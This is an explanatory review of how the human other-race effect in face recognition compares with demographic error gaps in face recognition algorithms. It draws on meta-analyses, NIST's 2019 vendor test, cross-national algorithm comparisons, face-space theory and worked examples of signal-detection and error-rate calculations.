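# What human other-race face effects suggest about model failures on underrepresented populations

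## The other-race effect and how face recognition models are tested

People recognise faces of their own racial group more accurately than faces of other groups. Psychologists call this the other-race effect, the own-race bias or the cross-race effect, and have studied it for more than fifty years. *Accuracy comparison across face recognition algorithms* (Cavazos, Phillips and colleagues, 2019) reviewed about thirty years of tests of face recognition software and found that the accuracy of nearly every algorithm also differed with the race of the face.

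Limited experience is an obvious possible cause of both the other-race effect in people and models' errors on underrepresented groups. Most people grow up mainly among faces of their own group, and a model's training photographs may also come mainly from some groups. Even if both do worse on the kinds of face they have seen less often, the reasons may differ. This matters because a remedy that works on people is likely to work on models only if it acts on a shared cause.

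Part of the human research began with a criminal case. In 1971 a Florida grand jury indicted five Black men for a murder during a robbery in Tallahassee. No forensic evidence tied them to the scene, but five White eyewitnesses identified them, and juries convicted two of them before investigators hired by the defence found the real perpetrators. The court had refused to let a psychologist testify about the unreliability of identification across racial lines, partly because hardly any studies existed. *Thirty Years of Investigating the Own-Race Bias in Memory for Faces* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) opens with this case and reviews the studies that followed. Brigham was among those searching for evidence at the time of the trials.

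### Measuring recognition in people

Most experiments on the other-race effect have two phases. Observers first study a series of faces, then look at a longer series and say whether each face is old (one they studied) or new. *Judgment of Learning Reactivity for Emotional Faces* (Lemler, Bialer and Chang, 2026) reports a recent example, run online with 74 Black and 81 White observers as part of a study on whether rating one's own learning improves memory. Each observer saw 36 faces, half Black and half White, for two seconds each, did arithmetic for two minutes, and then judged 72 faces, 36 of them new. The researchers had matched each new face to an old one on features such as face shape and hairstyle. People who had looked happy or angry in the first phase had neutral expressions in the second, so observers had to recognise the person and not just the photograph.

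A "yes" to an old face is a hit, and a "yes" to a new face is a false alarm. Neither rate means much alone, because an observer who answers "yes" every time scores 100% hits. Psychologists therefore combine them into two measures. Discriminability, written d′, expresses how well the observer separates old faces from new ones. The response criterion, written C, expresses how much evidence the observer wants before answering "yes". With H for the hit rate and F for the false alarm rate:

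d′ = z(H) − z(F)

C = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the observer is guessing. A positive C means the observer is strict, or reluctant to say "yes", and a negative C means they are lenient.

The White observers in this experiment had the same hit rate for both groups of faces, 55%, or about 10 of the 18 old faces in each group. Their false alarms differed. They wrongly recognised 17% of the new White faces (about 3 of 18) and 31% of the new Black faces (between 5 and 6 of 18). For White faces, z(0.55) is 0.13 and z(0.17) is −0.95, which gives a d′ of 1.08. For Black faces d′ comes to 0.62. Working through all four combinations in the same way gives these values:

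| Observers | Faces | Hits | False alarms | d′ | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | White | 55% | 17% | 1.08 | 0.41 |
| White | Black | 55% | 31% | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Black | Black | 61% | 30% | 0.80 | 0.12 |
| Black | White | 52% | 26% | 0.69 | 0.30 |

Lemler and colleagues calculated d′ for each person before averaging, which gives somewhat higher figures than these, but either way each group of observers did better on its own group's faces.

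The effect appears even without a long memory test. In a same–different matching task, observers judge whether two faces, shown together or moments apart, belong to one person. Wang, Laming and Andrews (2022), in *Covariation in the recognition of own-race and other-race faces*, found an own-race advantage both in a matching task and when observers sorted photographs into piles, one per person. Matching is the human task closest to what face recognition software does.

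### The size of the effect and its proposed causes

Meissner and Brigham pooled 39 articles covering 91 separate samples and 4,996 people. The odds of a hit were 1.4 times as high for own-race faces, and the odds of a false alarm were 1.56 times as high for other-race faces. Discriminability was 0.82 standard deviations higher for own-race faces, and this effect accounted for 15% of the variability across studies. Observers also applied a stricter criterion to own-race faces, but the difference was much smaller (0.30 standard deviations, about 1% of the variability). Singh, Mellinger and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Cross-Race Contact Improve Cross-Race Face Perception?* that the usual name "own-race bias" is therefore a little misleading, because "bias" in these measures means a shift of criterion, and most of the effect is a loss of discriminability.

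A later, larger analysis, Lee and Penrod's *Three-level meta-analysis of the other-race bias in facial identification* (2022), combined 159 articles published between 1969 and 2021, with nearly 25,000 participants. Like the earlier one, it found more hits, fewer false alarms, better discriminability and a stricter criterion for own-race faces. Lee and Penrod describe the pooled effects as moderate in size. The effect persisted through decades of growing racial diversity, though its size may have changed. In Meissner and Brigham's data, the advantage in discriminability fell from 1.35 standard deviations in the 1970s to 0.64 in the 1990s, while the difference in false alarms grew.

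Both averages rely heavily on White observers, who made up 56% of the samples in the first analysis and 59% in the second. In the 2001 data, White observers also showed a larger effect on discriminability (1.06 standard deviations) than Black observers (0.66). Töredi, Mansour and colleagues argue in *The Impact of Minority Status on the Cross-Race Effect* that the effect looks more universal than it is because so many studies pair observers from a country's majority with faces from a minority. People in a minority see majority faces every day, and many studies of non-White observers find no effect.

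That argument rests on the assumption that experience matters. According to the contact hypothesis, people recognise other-race faces less well because they have had less experience with them. On the perceptual expertise account, this is because practice with a kind of face builds skill at picking out the information that distinguishes such faces from one another. Some versions describe this as a "face space" in which unfamiliar kinds of face crowd together. Social accounts attribute the effect to the observer's attention and motives, holding that people tend to register only an outsider's group but take the trouble to tell members of their own group apart. The accounts overlap, and all of them predict that contact helps, although the measured link between contact and recognition is weak.

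### How a face recognition network works

A face recognition network converts a photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. To get useful embeddings, engineers first train the network to name the people in a large labelled collection. Each person in the collection is one training identity, usually with many images. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes a widely used version of this method. One of its training sets held 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, or about 68 per person.

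The network receives a small aligned crop of the face, 112 by 112 pixels, and reduces it to 512 numbers, called an embedding. The method rescales each embedding to a fixed length, so that it represents a direction in 512-dimensional space. During training, each identity also has a direction, which serves as a rough centre for that person's images. For each photograph, the training procedure measures the angles to the correct person's centre and to everyone else's, then adjusts the network to shrink the correct angle relative to the others. ArcFace adds a fixed margin of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) to the correct angle, so an image counts as well placed only if it lies much closer to its own centre than to any other. In the experiments, the correct angle started near 90 degrees and ended near 30.

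After training, the engineers discard the centres and keep the part that computes embeddings. The system can then compare photographs of people who were not in the training set. To test this, Deng and colleagues removed anyone who appeared in their tests from the training data. The system compares two photographs by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. In two dimensions, the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine similarity of 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. The system reports a match if the similarity exceeds a chosen value, called the decision threshold.

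This training objective does not refer to race, so differences between groups must come from elsewhere, such as the choice of people in the training set, the quality of their photographs or the threshold. The labels may also contribute. Deng and colleagues used annotators chosen by ethnicity to clean their data, reasoning that borderline images are very hard to judge for someone unfamiliar with the person. Human difficulty with other-race faces could therefore leave errors in a training set, although they did not measure whether it had.

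### Scoring a network

Testers give the network pairs of photographs, some showing one person twice and some showing two people. A false match occurs when the system takes two people for one. A false non-match occurs when it fails to connect two images of the same person. The consequences can be very unequal. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) pointed out when it published a large test in 2019 that a false non-match at a phone's lock screen usually means the user has to try again. A false match in a database search, however, puts the wrong person on a list for further scrutiny.

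Raising the threshold reduces false matches and increases false non-matches. Operators commonly set the threshold so that false matches are rare, say one in 10,000 comparisons of different people, and then measure the share of same-person pairs that still match. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) instead summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair scores higher than a randomly chosen different-person pair, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

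AUC can hide a difference that matters in use. Cavazos and colleagues compared four algorithms on East Asian and Caucasian faces. The newest had a near-perfect AUC for both, 0.9999 for East Asian faces and 0.9997 for Caucasian ones. But at the very low false match rates that real applications require, it was more accurate on Caucasian faces. Measured accuracy also depends on which different-person pairs are tested. Pairs that differ in race or gender are easy to tell apart, so a test full of them overstates accuracy. When Cavazos and colleagues allowed only pairs of the same race and gender, measured accuracy fell, most clearly for the two older algorithms. Matched new faces prevent the same overstatement in the human experiment.

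The human and machine measures correspond fairly closely. A false alarm corresponds to a false match, a miss (an old face called new) to a false non-match, d′ to AUC, and the response criterion to the decision threshold. The last correspondence is the loosest, because an observer may be stricter with some faces than with others, while a deployed system typically applies one threshold to everyone. The international standard ISO/IEC 19795-10 also recommends testing with a single threshold and reporting separate error rates for each group, according to *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2026).

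Even the human criterion shift may be less of a choice than it seems. Meissner and Brigham discuss McClelland and Chappell's model of memory, in which the criterion stays fixed. Experience instead changes how familiar old and new items feel, which shifts the calculated value of C. If the model is right, people are more like a system with a fixed threshold than the formula suggests.

### Interaction and gap

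The other-race effect is a statistical interaction, meaning that accuracy depends on the combination of the observer's group and the face's group. A demographic error gap is a difference in a model's error rate between groups of people, whatever its cause. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (2026) reports such a gap on FairFace, a collection of real photographs with seven race labels. One system's false match rate ranged from 0.3 times the median (White faces) to 2.5 times the median (Indian faces), and the highest rate was 8.7 times the lowest. Because these figures come from a single system, the equivalent of one observer, they cannot reveal an interaction.

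The experiment with Black and White observers shows how the other-race effect can mix with differences in difficulty between the sets of faces. White observers had an own-race advantage of 0.46 in d′, and Black observers had one of 0.11. Averaged over both groups, White faces were easier by 0.175. One simple reading is that everyone has an own-race advantage of 0.285 and that this set of White faces was easier for everyone by 0.175. These add up to 0.46 for White observers and partly cancel for Black observers, leaving 0.11. If the researchers had tested only White observers, they would have attributed the whole 0.46 to the other-race effect, even though, on this reading, more than a third of it came from the faces or the photographs.

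The same caution applies to the pooled human figures, since Meissner and Brigham included studies that had tested only one group of observers. The strongest evidence is a crossover, in which each group of observers does better on faces of its own race. An interaction can exist without a crossover, for example if White observers do better on White faces and Black observers do equally well on both. In an early review, 6 of 13 studies met the criterion of a complete crossover between Black and White observers, though 11 showed some sign of the effect.

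Comparisons also depend on how researchers assign people to groups, and race labels are coarse. Cavazos and colleagues note that race is not biologically categorical and that racial categories fit people of mixed race badly. NIST had no race labels for three of the four photograph collections in its 2019 test, so it used the majority group of each person's country of origin. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026), 19 raters sorted computer-generated faces into six race categories, and only the labels Asian, Black and White proved reliable. "Asian" may mean East Asian in one study and cover several regions in another, so gaps reported under the same label can concern different populations.

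The closest equivalent to an observer's race in a network is the make-up of its training set. Testing for a machine version of the other-race effect therefore requires at least two networks with similar designs, each trained mainly on a different group and tested on the same photographs. If both networks are less accurate on the same group, uneven exposure during training cannot fully explain the gap.

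## Whether model error gaps reverse the way human ones do

If uneven experience causes an error gap, a system that learned mainly from the other group's faces should show the opposite gap. Most results fall between a full reversal and no change.

A little arithmetic helps in reading such results. Suppose system A learned mainly from White faces and system B mainly from East Asian faces. Let a and b stand for each system's accuracy on White faces minus its accuracy on East Asian faces. Then:

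part due to training = (a − b) / 2

part due to the faces = (a + b) / 2

The same calculation separated the own-race advantage from the difficulty of the faces in the memory experiment described earlier. It assumes that training helps both systems equally and that the effects of training and face difficulty add up. A crossover appears only when the training effect is larger than the difficulty effect. When it is smaller, both systems do better on the same group of faces, though by different amounts, and experience may still matter a good deal.

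If the error gap reverses between systems developed in different countries, that is good evidence that something in their development matters. If it doesn't reverse, that is weaker evidence that development doesn't matter, because every developer may have had few photographs of the same groups. Developers seldom publish their training sets, so the main studies use the developer's country as a stand-in for the faces a system learned from.

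### Western and East Asian algorithms

*An Other-Race Effect for Face Recognition Algorithms* (Phillips, Jiang and colleagues, 2011) reported the first direct test. It covered 13 algorithms that research groups had entered in a 2006 NIST competition, before deep networks became dominant in the field. Eight came from France, Germany and the United States, and five from China, Japan and Korea.

The researchers merged each regional set of algorithms into one "fusion" algorithm. Because each algorithm scores similarity on its own scale, they first subtracted the algorithm's median from each of its scores and divided by its median absolute deviation, which measures how far scores typically lie from the median. They then added up the rescaled scores for each pair of faces. A score two of these deviations above an algorithm's median added 2 to the pair's total.

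In the first experiment, both fusions compared all the available pairs of East Asian faces (about 205,000) and of Caucasian faces (about 3.4 million), all from people aged 18 to 35. One photograph in each pair had studio lighting and the other had uncontrolled lighting, as in a corridor. For each group of faces separately, the researchers calculated the share of same-person pairs that a fusion accepted at a given false match rate. At the low false match rates needed for security systems, the Western fusion did better on Caucasian faces and the East Asian fusion did better on East Asian faces. Performance was also generally better on East Asian faces.

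The second experiment used only 40 pairs of faces from each group, all of young adults, with both faces in a pair of the same sex. The researchers chose pairs of medium difficulty, which about half the algorithms had judged correctly. This time they measured AUC, which covers all thresholds, and the crossover disappeared. Both fusions did better on Caucasian faces, but the gap was far larger for the Western fusion.

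Students at the University of Texas at Dallas, 16 Caucasian and 10 East Asian, judged the same pairs after seeing each for two seconds. The Caucasian students did much better on Caucasian faces, and the East Asian students did slightly better on East Asian ones. This interaction was statistically significant despite the small sample. The students' accuracy changed less between the two groups of faces than the accuracy of either fusion did.

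In the arithmetic above, the part due to training had the same sign in both experiments, but the part due to the faces changed sign. East Asian faces were easier overall in one experiment and Caucasian faces in the other. Phillips and colleagues attributed this change mainly to the measure, because another analysis of the same competition, which used matched pairs, had also found an East Asian advantage at low false match rates. But the two experiments differed in the pairs as well as the measure, so they cannot show which caused the change.

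The researchers also could not check what the algorithms had learned from, because the competitors had submitted finished programs without their training data. All the research groups had taken part in an earlier challenge whose images were 70% Caucasian and 22% East Asian, and they probably trained on those images. The East Asian developers may have added more East Asian faces. If so, their algorithms resembled the East Asian students in Dallas, who lived among a Caucasian majority and had experience of both groups. That would explain why the East Asian fusion had the smaller gap in the second experiment. This is plausible, but a developer might also have adjusted an algorithm's design until it worked on local faces. Experiments that retrain one network design on different groups, discussed in the next section, can rule this out.

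### NIST's test of 189 algorithms

In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) followed with a much larger test of 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers, using 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. False match rates often differed between demographic groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false non-match rates usually differed by a factor of less than 3.

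To test for differences between countries, the researchers had 126 algorithms each make 195 billion comparisons between good-quality photographs of different people, taken from applications for immigration benefits. They set each algorithm's threshold beforehand, at the level that produced 3 false matches per 100,000 comparisons on American police photographs of White men. At that threshold, most algorithms made the fewest false matches on Eastern European faces and many more on African and East Asian faces.

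Some algorithms from China were an exception, with low false match rates on East Asian faces, sometimes lower than on Caucasian faces. Grother and colleagues published detailed results for one of them, from the Shanghai company Yitu, and for an algorithm from Imperial College London. The table converts some of these results into false matches per 100,000 comparisons, each between two men aged 35 to 50 who were born in the same country.

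| Country of birth | Imperial College London | Yitu |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| China | 102 | 3.0 |
| Vietnam | 148 | 11 |
| Japan | 89 | 14 |
| Philippines | 129 | 30 |
| Ghana | 62 | 19 |
| Somalia | 676 | 251 |

The Imperial algorithm confused Chinese men 30 times as often as Polish men. For Yitu's algorithm the ratio was 0.94, a very slight reversal. The earlier arithmetic works here too, except that the two parts multiply instead of adding. A factor of just over 5 makes Chinese faces harder for both algorithms, and a factor of nearly 6 depends on the algorithm. Multiplying the first factor by the second gives the Imperial algorithm's 30, and dividing it by the second gives Yitu's 0.94.

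Yitu's algorithm was also one of the most accurate in the test, so part of its advantage on Chinese faces may be general quality. Its false match rate was 34 times lower than the Imperial algorithm's for Chinese men, 13 times lower for Vietnamese men, 6 times lower for Japanese men, 4 times lower for Filipino men, and only about 3 times lower for men from Ghana and Somalia. General quality might account for a factor of about 3, but experience with Chinese faces would predict the much larger improvement on those faces and the smaller one on faces from nearby countries. Yitu told a meeting in 2017 that its training data included about a billion photographs of Chinese nationals. It is not known whether Yitu trained on anything else.

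These results show only half of a crossover. The researchers set every threshold on White American men, so nearly all algorithms, including those from China, came close to the target rate on Eastern European faces. The test therefore cannot show whether Chinese algorithms are worse than Western algorithms on White faces, as the human pattern would suggest. Phillips and colleagues could measure both halves because they held the false match rate equal for each group of faces and compared how many same-person pairs each fusion accepted.

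Algorithms developed in China did not always avoid the gap, either. Those from seven Chinese developers, including Megvii, Hikvision, Dahua and Yitu, had much lower false match rates than usual across East Asia. Star Hybrid's algorithm had lower rates only in comparisons that involved Chinese faces. Algorithms from Deepglint and Sensetime had the usual high rates throughout East Asia. The NIST report lists another developer, Alphaface, in both the low-rate and high-rate groups. Algorithms from the few developers in India and Bangladesh had no advantage on South Asian faces. These companies may have trained on the same public photographs as everyone else, but nobody outside them knows. Grother and colleagues concluded that training data "or perhaps some other factor intrinsic to the development" can reduce particular gaps. They did not train any algorithms or investigate causes.

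Other gaps in the same test did not reverse. In most of the photograph collections, most algorithms made two to five times as many false matches on women as on men. Almost every algorithm had its highest false match rate on Somali faces, and Yitu's algorithm had a rate nearly 80 times its rate on Polish faces. The researchers rejected mislabelled photographs and a small sample as explanations for the Somali result, since it rested on 1.7 million comparisons among 1,974 men. Headscarves might have contributed to the false matches among women, but almost all the men were bareheaded.

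Experience may still have contributed to the Somali result. The test included no developer from an African country, so it probably included no algorithm trained mainly on East African faces, and a reversal cannot be tested without one. The same problem affects the results for West Africa. Grother and colleagues regard Yitu's algorithm as proof that high false match rates there are avoidable, although its rates for men from Ghana, Liberia and Nigeria were still three to six times the target.

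False non-matches followed a different pattern. In American police photographs, algorithms missed more same-person pairs among Asian people and American Indians, and fewest among Black people. In lower-quality photographs from border crossings, they generally missed most among people born in Africa and the Caribbean. The order of the groups changed even though the algorithms were the same, so a fair test of training must use the same photographs for every system. Otherwise, a change in image quality could look like an effect of training.

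The police photographs also show how a machine gap can differ in kind from the human effect. Black faces produced more false matches than White faces but no more false non-matches, which suggests that pairs of Black faces tend to get higher similarity scores whether or not they show the same person. This resembles a lenient response criterion in people, whereas the other-race effect is mostly reduced discriminability.

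NIST continues to test new algorithms, and its *FRTE Demographics* page summarises how both error rates vary with age, sex and race. The gaps have persisted through several generations of software. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) describes the disparities as persistent in the September 2026 results, even though the most accurate developers have changed.

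### Gaps in the unexpected direction, and missing gaps

Phillips and colleagues cite three studies from 2004 to 2008 in which face recognition algorithms did better on East Asian faces than on Caucasian ones, and East Asian faces also had an overall advantage in their own first experiment. The training data of these older algorithms are mostly unknown, but if they resembled the images available at the time, they included far fewer East Asian faces than Caucasian ones. Lack of exposure alone would then have made the algorithms worse on East Asian faces, so something else, perhaps the particular photographs or the strict false match rate, must have outweighed it.

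*Investigating the other race effect* (2023), a British study, provides more recent evidence against a simple exposure account. It gave people and a deep network the same matching task. The researchers paired a photograph of each of 20 White and 20 Black celebrities, all unknown in the UK, with another photograph of the same person and with one of someone who fitted the same description. Then 100 White and 95 Black UK residents rated how likely each pair was to show the same person. White observers had an average AUC of 0.81 for both groups of faces, while Black observers scored 0.87 on Black faces and 0.83 on White faces.

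The researchers call this partial support for an other-race effect, since only Black observers had an own-race advantage. This is odd under the contact hypothesis, because about 85% of the British population is White and 3.5% is Black, so Black residents should have plenty of experience with White faces and White residents relatively little with Black ones. The interaction was statistically significant, and the earlier arithmetic suggests a simpler reading. If everyone had an own-race advantage of 0.02 and this set of Black faces was easier for everyone by 0.02, the two would cancel for White observers and add up to 0.04 for Black observers, which matches the data exactly. This is only one possible reading, since the evidence that the Black faces were easier is borderline (p = 0.052). On either reading, the human effect was small. The study did not measure contact, so we can't tell whether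 experience with the other group had reduced the effect.

Other matching studies have also found only part of the expected pattern. *Investigating the other race effect* discusses a sorting experiment by Tüttenberg and Wiese (2019) in which White participants made fewer errors with own-race faces but East Asian participants living in the UK did not. Mallick and colleagues (2022) used morphs, which are computer-made blends of two people's faces, to test White and East Asian participants at an American university. They reported a partial other-race effect, but according to *Investigating the other race effect*, there was no effect when the analysis covered only pairs of unaltered photographs. A comparison between people and networks can therefore start from a human effect that is weak or missing in matching, the task where the two are easiest to compare.

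The network in the British study was trained on about 3 million images of 7,485 people, 84.7% of them White. The researchers scored it by how much farther apart it placed embeddings of a person and their lookalike than two embeddings of the same person. A larger gap meant the network separated the two people better. The researchers found no significant difference in this score between Black and White faces and concluded that the network was equally accurate on both.

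The data do not support such a firm conclusion. The observed difference was half a standard deviation, which psychologists usually call medium-sized. With 20 people in each group, a test like this would miss a true difference of that size about two times in three. The reported Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit a real difference and no difference, was 0.84, close enough to 1 to favour neither. The network's separation was 4.8 standard deviations for White faces and 2.3 for Black faces, measured against its variation from person to person, so it was much less consistent on the group it had seen less. Even so, it told the pairs apart well in both groups. An unbalanced training set does not guarantee a gap large enough to detect in a small test with good photographs.

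### Whether people and networks find the same pairs hard

Average accuracy is weak evidence of how a system reaches its answers, because two systems can have the same error rate and be wrong about entirely different faces. Researchers can learn more by checking whether people and networks get the same pairs of faces wrong.

*Investigating the other race effect* offers some evidence that human and network measures of facial similarity agree. Another 196 people, about half Black and half White, rated how similar the two faces in each pair looked. The closer the network placed two photographs, the more similar people judged them to be, for both groups of raters and both groups of faces. Results from a much simpler algorithm based on principal components analysis, which summarises the main ways in which images differ, did not correlate with the ratings.

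Some of this agreement may be easy to achieve. People rated same-person pairs 4.95 out of 7 on average and different-person pairs 3.16, so any system that can tell the two kinds of pair apart will agree with people to some extent, even if it uses quite different features. The simple algorithm could not tell them apart, so it could not agree with people in this way. A stronger test would measure agreement separately within each kind of pair.

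The British researchers also cite a study by Hancock, Somai and Mileva (2020) as earlier evidence that people and networks broadly agree about which faces are similar. That study is titled *Convolutional neural net face recognition works in non-human-like ways*, but the title is compatible with broad agreement because a network can rank most pairs of faces much as people do while relying on different information.

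*Human-Machine Comparison for Cross-Race Face Verification* (Jeckeln, Marquis and colleagues, 2023) describes a very hard matching test with Black and White faces. To build it, the researchers used an openly available ArcFace network to search a large collection for photographs of different people that the network placed close together and photographs of one person that it placed far apart. After checking the pairs by eye, they had 83, on which the network's AUC was 0.58, little better than chance. Then 37 students judged all 83 pairs, and the researchers kept the 20 that had fooled the most students, choosing equal numbers of Black and White faces and of same-person and different-person pairs.

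They then scored the ArcFace network again on only those 20 pairs. Its AUC fell from 0.65 to 0.20 for Black faces and from 0.50 to 0.12 for White faces. An AUC that far below 0.5 means the network usually gave a higher score to two different people than to two photographs of one person. If the students' mistakes had been unrelated to the network's, picking the students' hardest pairs should have left its AUC roughly unchanged. The students and the network evidently made mistakes on many of the same pairs. However, each new AUC is based on only five same-person and five different-person pairs, which were chosen partly using the network.

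The agreement did not extend to other networks. A second open network, which used the Inception-ResNet design, scored a perfect 1.00 on the ten White pairs and 0.72 on the ten Black pairs. Two commercial systems, from Idemia and Rank One Computing, made no errors. The full group of 105 participants, which included the original 37 students, had median AUCs between 0.60 and 0.67. The pairs were hard for people and for ArcFace, but the photographs must have contained enough information to identify everyone, because the commercial systems did so.

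The second open network's results also show how much a measured gap can depend on the choice of pairs. It did much better on White faces, but the pairs had been selected with the help of another network, which did slightly better on Black faces on those same pairs. A gap on 20 specially chosen pairs is a poor guide to the gap on ordinary photographs. For the same reason, the perfect scores do not show that the commercial systems work equally well for all groups, as Jeckeln and colleagues point out. All the photographs were frontal, and a test on which a system makes no errors cannot reveal a gap between groups.

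Agreement about which face pairs are hard shows that people and some networks are sensitive to overlapping visual information. It also makes it less likely that the networks' errors are arbitrary faults unrelated to how faces look. But it does not show that people and networks acquired their difficulty in the same way. Two sisters may look alike to an observer with years of practice and to one with none, and poor lighting can hide the same feature from a person and a network whatever either has learned. Disagreement would not settle the question either, since two learners might both depend on experience and still learn different features from it.

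Evidence for a shared cause would have to show that people's agreement with a network depends on the observer's race. Researchers could train one network mainly on White faces and another mainly on Black faces, then find the face pairs that are harder for one network than for the other. If uneven experience affects people and networks alike, White observers should do relatively badly on the pairs that are harder for the first network, and Black observers on those that are harder for the second. Pairs that are equally hard for both networks would drop out of the comparison. The British study had only one trained network, and its distances tracked the ratings of Black and White people alike, as they would if the agreement came largely from the photographs. Jeckeln and colleagues chose their 20 pairs so that race made no difference to human accuracy, which removed the effect this comparison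 would need.

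## How uneven experience makes unfamiliar faces look alike

Uneven experience can cause recognition errors only if it changes how a person or a network represents faces. The best-known account of that change is face space, a model that the psychologist Tim Valentine published in 1991. It treats each face as a point in a space where distance represents difference. In the model, experience tunes perception to the differences among familiar kinds of faces, so those faces lie far apart while less familiar kinds crowd together. The model suits a comparison of people with networks because a network's embeddings are also points in such a space.

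### Face space

*Face-space* (Valentine, Lewis and Hills, 2014) restates the model and reviews the research that followed it. The model represents each face as a point in a space, and the closer two points are, the more alike the faces look to the observer. The dimensions of the space are the properties the observer uses to tell faces apart. They could be simple measurements, such as the distance between the eyes, or overall impressions, such as age or masculinity. The model doesn't specify what the dimensions are or how many there are, though Lewis later estimated from how people recognize caricatures that there are between 15 and 22.

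The faces a person has met follow a bell curve on every dimension, so they are densest around the centre of the space. Faces near the centre look typical, and faces far from it look distinctive.

Observers also make errors in placing a face, and this "encoding error" is larger when they see the face only briefly or upside down. In one version of the model, the observer recognises a face if its point lands close enough to a stored face and clearly closer to that one than to any other. A small error is therefore more likely to cause confusion where faces are crowded than where they are sparse. This means distinctive faces should be easier to recognise than typical ones, and turning faces upside down should impair recognition of typical ones more. Valentine's experiments supported both predictions.

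The explanation of the other-race effect also assumes that experience selects and weights the dimensions to separate the faces a person meets. Suppose someone has met faces of only one group and then begins to meet faces of another. The new faces go into the existing space, where they form a separate cluster because their average differs from the familiar one. The cluster is dense because the space gives little weight to some features that vary a lot among the new faces and heavy weight to some that barely vary, so the observer confuses its members. Papesh and Goldinger (2010) found this arrangement when they mapped how similar Black and White faces looked to observers. The other-race faces formed a denser cluster, and the grouping depended on the structure of the faces, not on skin tone.

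Face space is usually drawn in two dimensions, which can mislead. With 1,000 dimensions, almost every face would lie about 32 standard deviations (the square root of 1,000) from the centre, and hardly any near it. The centre is still the densest point, so the predictions about typical and distinctive faces still hold. But if only a few of many dimensions are poorly suited to a group, the average distance between its faces may shrink by only a few per cent.

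### An example with two features

A small calculation shows how tuning of this kind could produce an error gap. Suppose faces vary on two features, x and y. People in group A differ a lot on x, with a standard deviation of 3, and little on y, with a standard deviation of 1. In group B it is the other way round. Both groups have the same average, and every image adds random measurement error with a standard deviation of 1 to each feature. The learner has room for only one feature, so it keeps the one on which the people in its training set differ more. If 90% of them come from group A, the variances are:

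variance on x = 0.9 × 3² + 0.1 × 1² = 8.2

variance on y = 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 3² = 1.8

The learner keeps x and discards y. It then declares a match whenever two images differ by less than 2 on x.

For two different people in group A, the difference on x has a variance of 2 × (9 + 1) = 20 and a standard deviation of 4.47. It falls below 2 in 34.5% of pairs, which are false matches. In group B, the variance is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 and the standard deviation is 2, so 68.3% of pairs are false matches. Two images of the same person differ only through measurement error, which is the same in both groups. Their difference has a standard deviation of 1.41 and exceeds 2 in 15.7% of pairs, so both groups have the same false non-match rate.

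If the learner keeps both features and uses the straight-line distance between images, a threshold of 2.72 leaves the rate of false non-matches at 15.7%. The two groups now have identical results:

| Features kept | Group | False matches | False non-matches | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x only | A | 34.5% | 15.7% | 0.81 |
| x only | B | 68.3% | 15.7% | 0.61 |
| x and y | A | 32.1% | 15.7% | 0.83 |
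| x and y | B | 32.1% | 15.7% | 0.83 |

The learner discarded y, the feature on which members of group B differed, even though they were no more alike than members of group A. A learner trained on 90% B would keep y and make the opposite errors, which is a complete crossover. A separate threshold for group B would not solve the problem, because it would only trade one kind of error for the other. Lowering B's false matches to 34.5% would take a threshold of 0.89, at which the learner would miss 52.7% of same-person pairs.

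The one-feature learner also reproduces the pattern in NIST's police photographs, where Black faces had extra false matches but no extra false non-matches. At a fixed threshold, the loss of discriminability from crowding can therefore look like a lenient criterion.

The number of features a learner can hold matters as much as the mix of faces in its training. With equal numbers of faces from A and B, both variances are 5, and a learner that can hold only one feature must still fail on one of the groups. People may face a mild version of this trade-off. Valentine and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which people who had learned to recognise faces of two groups well were slightly worse at recognising faces of their own group than people who had met only that group.

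### The first computer models

The first computer models of the other-race effect worked roughly by keeping whatever varied most in the training set. In *Simulating the “other-race effect” as a problem in perceptual learning*, O'Toole, Deffenbacher and colleagues (1991) tried to reproduce Feingold's 1914 claim, published in a criminal law journal, that people can tell members of a race apart in proportion to their contact with it. They trained a simple network to rebuild photographs of faces, each consisting of 33,975 pixel values. In effect, the network learned a set of blurry, face-like images called eigenvectors, which it added together in different proportions to rebuild a particular face. The method is equivalent to principal components analysis.

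One version of the model was trained on 95 Caucasian and 5 Japanese faces, and another on 95 Japanese and 5 Caucasian faces. Each version rebuilt faces that were not in its training set more accurately when they belonged to its majority group. Whichever group was in the minority, its rebuilt faces were also more similar to one another than those of the majority group, which is the crowding that face space predicts.

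Crowding did not lead directly to worse recognition, however. When O'Toole and colleagues tested how well each version distinguished the 100 faces it had learned from new ones, they found no advantage for the majority group. They suspected that five minority faces were too few for a fair test, and that race was probably among the strongest differences the network had learned. They then added a second memory of 40 Caucasian and 40 Japanese faces, meant to resemble the study phase of a human experiment, and gave the long-term memory three times as much weight as this new one. The version trained mainly on Caucasian faces now recognised Caucasian faces better than Japanese ones. The researchers had too few Japanese faces to run the opposite version, so they showed that crowding reversed when the majority group changed, but showed a recognition gap in only one direction.

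Furl, Phillips and O'Toole returned to the question in 2002 with face recognition algorithms of the time. According to Cavazos and colleagues, whose team included two of the three, accuracy differed by race only in algorithms that derived their features from training faces, such as those based on principal components analysis. There was no gap in algorithms that compared faces using visual features their designers had fixed in advance. Experience with a group therefore has to act while the features are forming. A system with fixed features can store any number of faces from a group without getting better at telling new ones apart, because storing faces doesn't change how it represents new ones.

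Although those fixed-feature algorithms showed no gap, others can be less accurate for some groups. Cavazos and colleagues also describe a 2012 study by Klare and colleagues that tested six algorithms, two of which could not be trained. All six were less accurate on Black faces than on those of other groups. Designers can choose features that suit one group better, and some sets of photographs may be harder for any algorithm.

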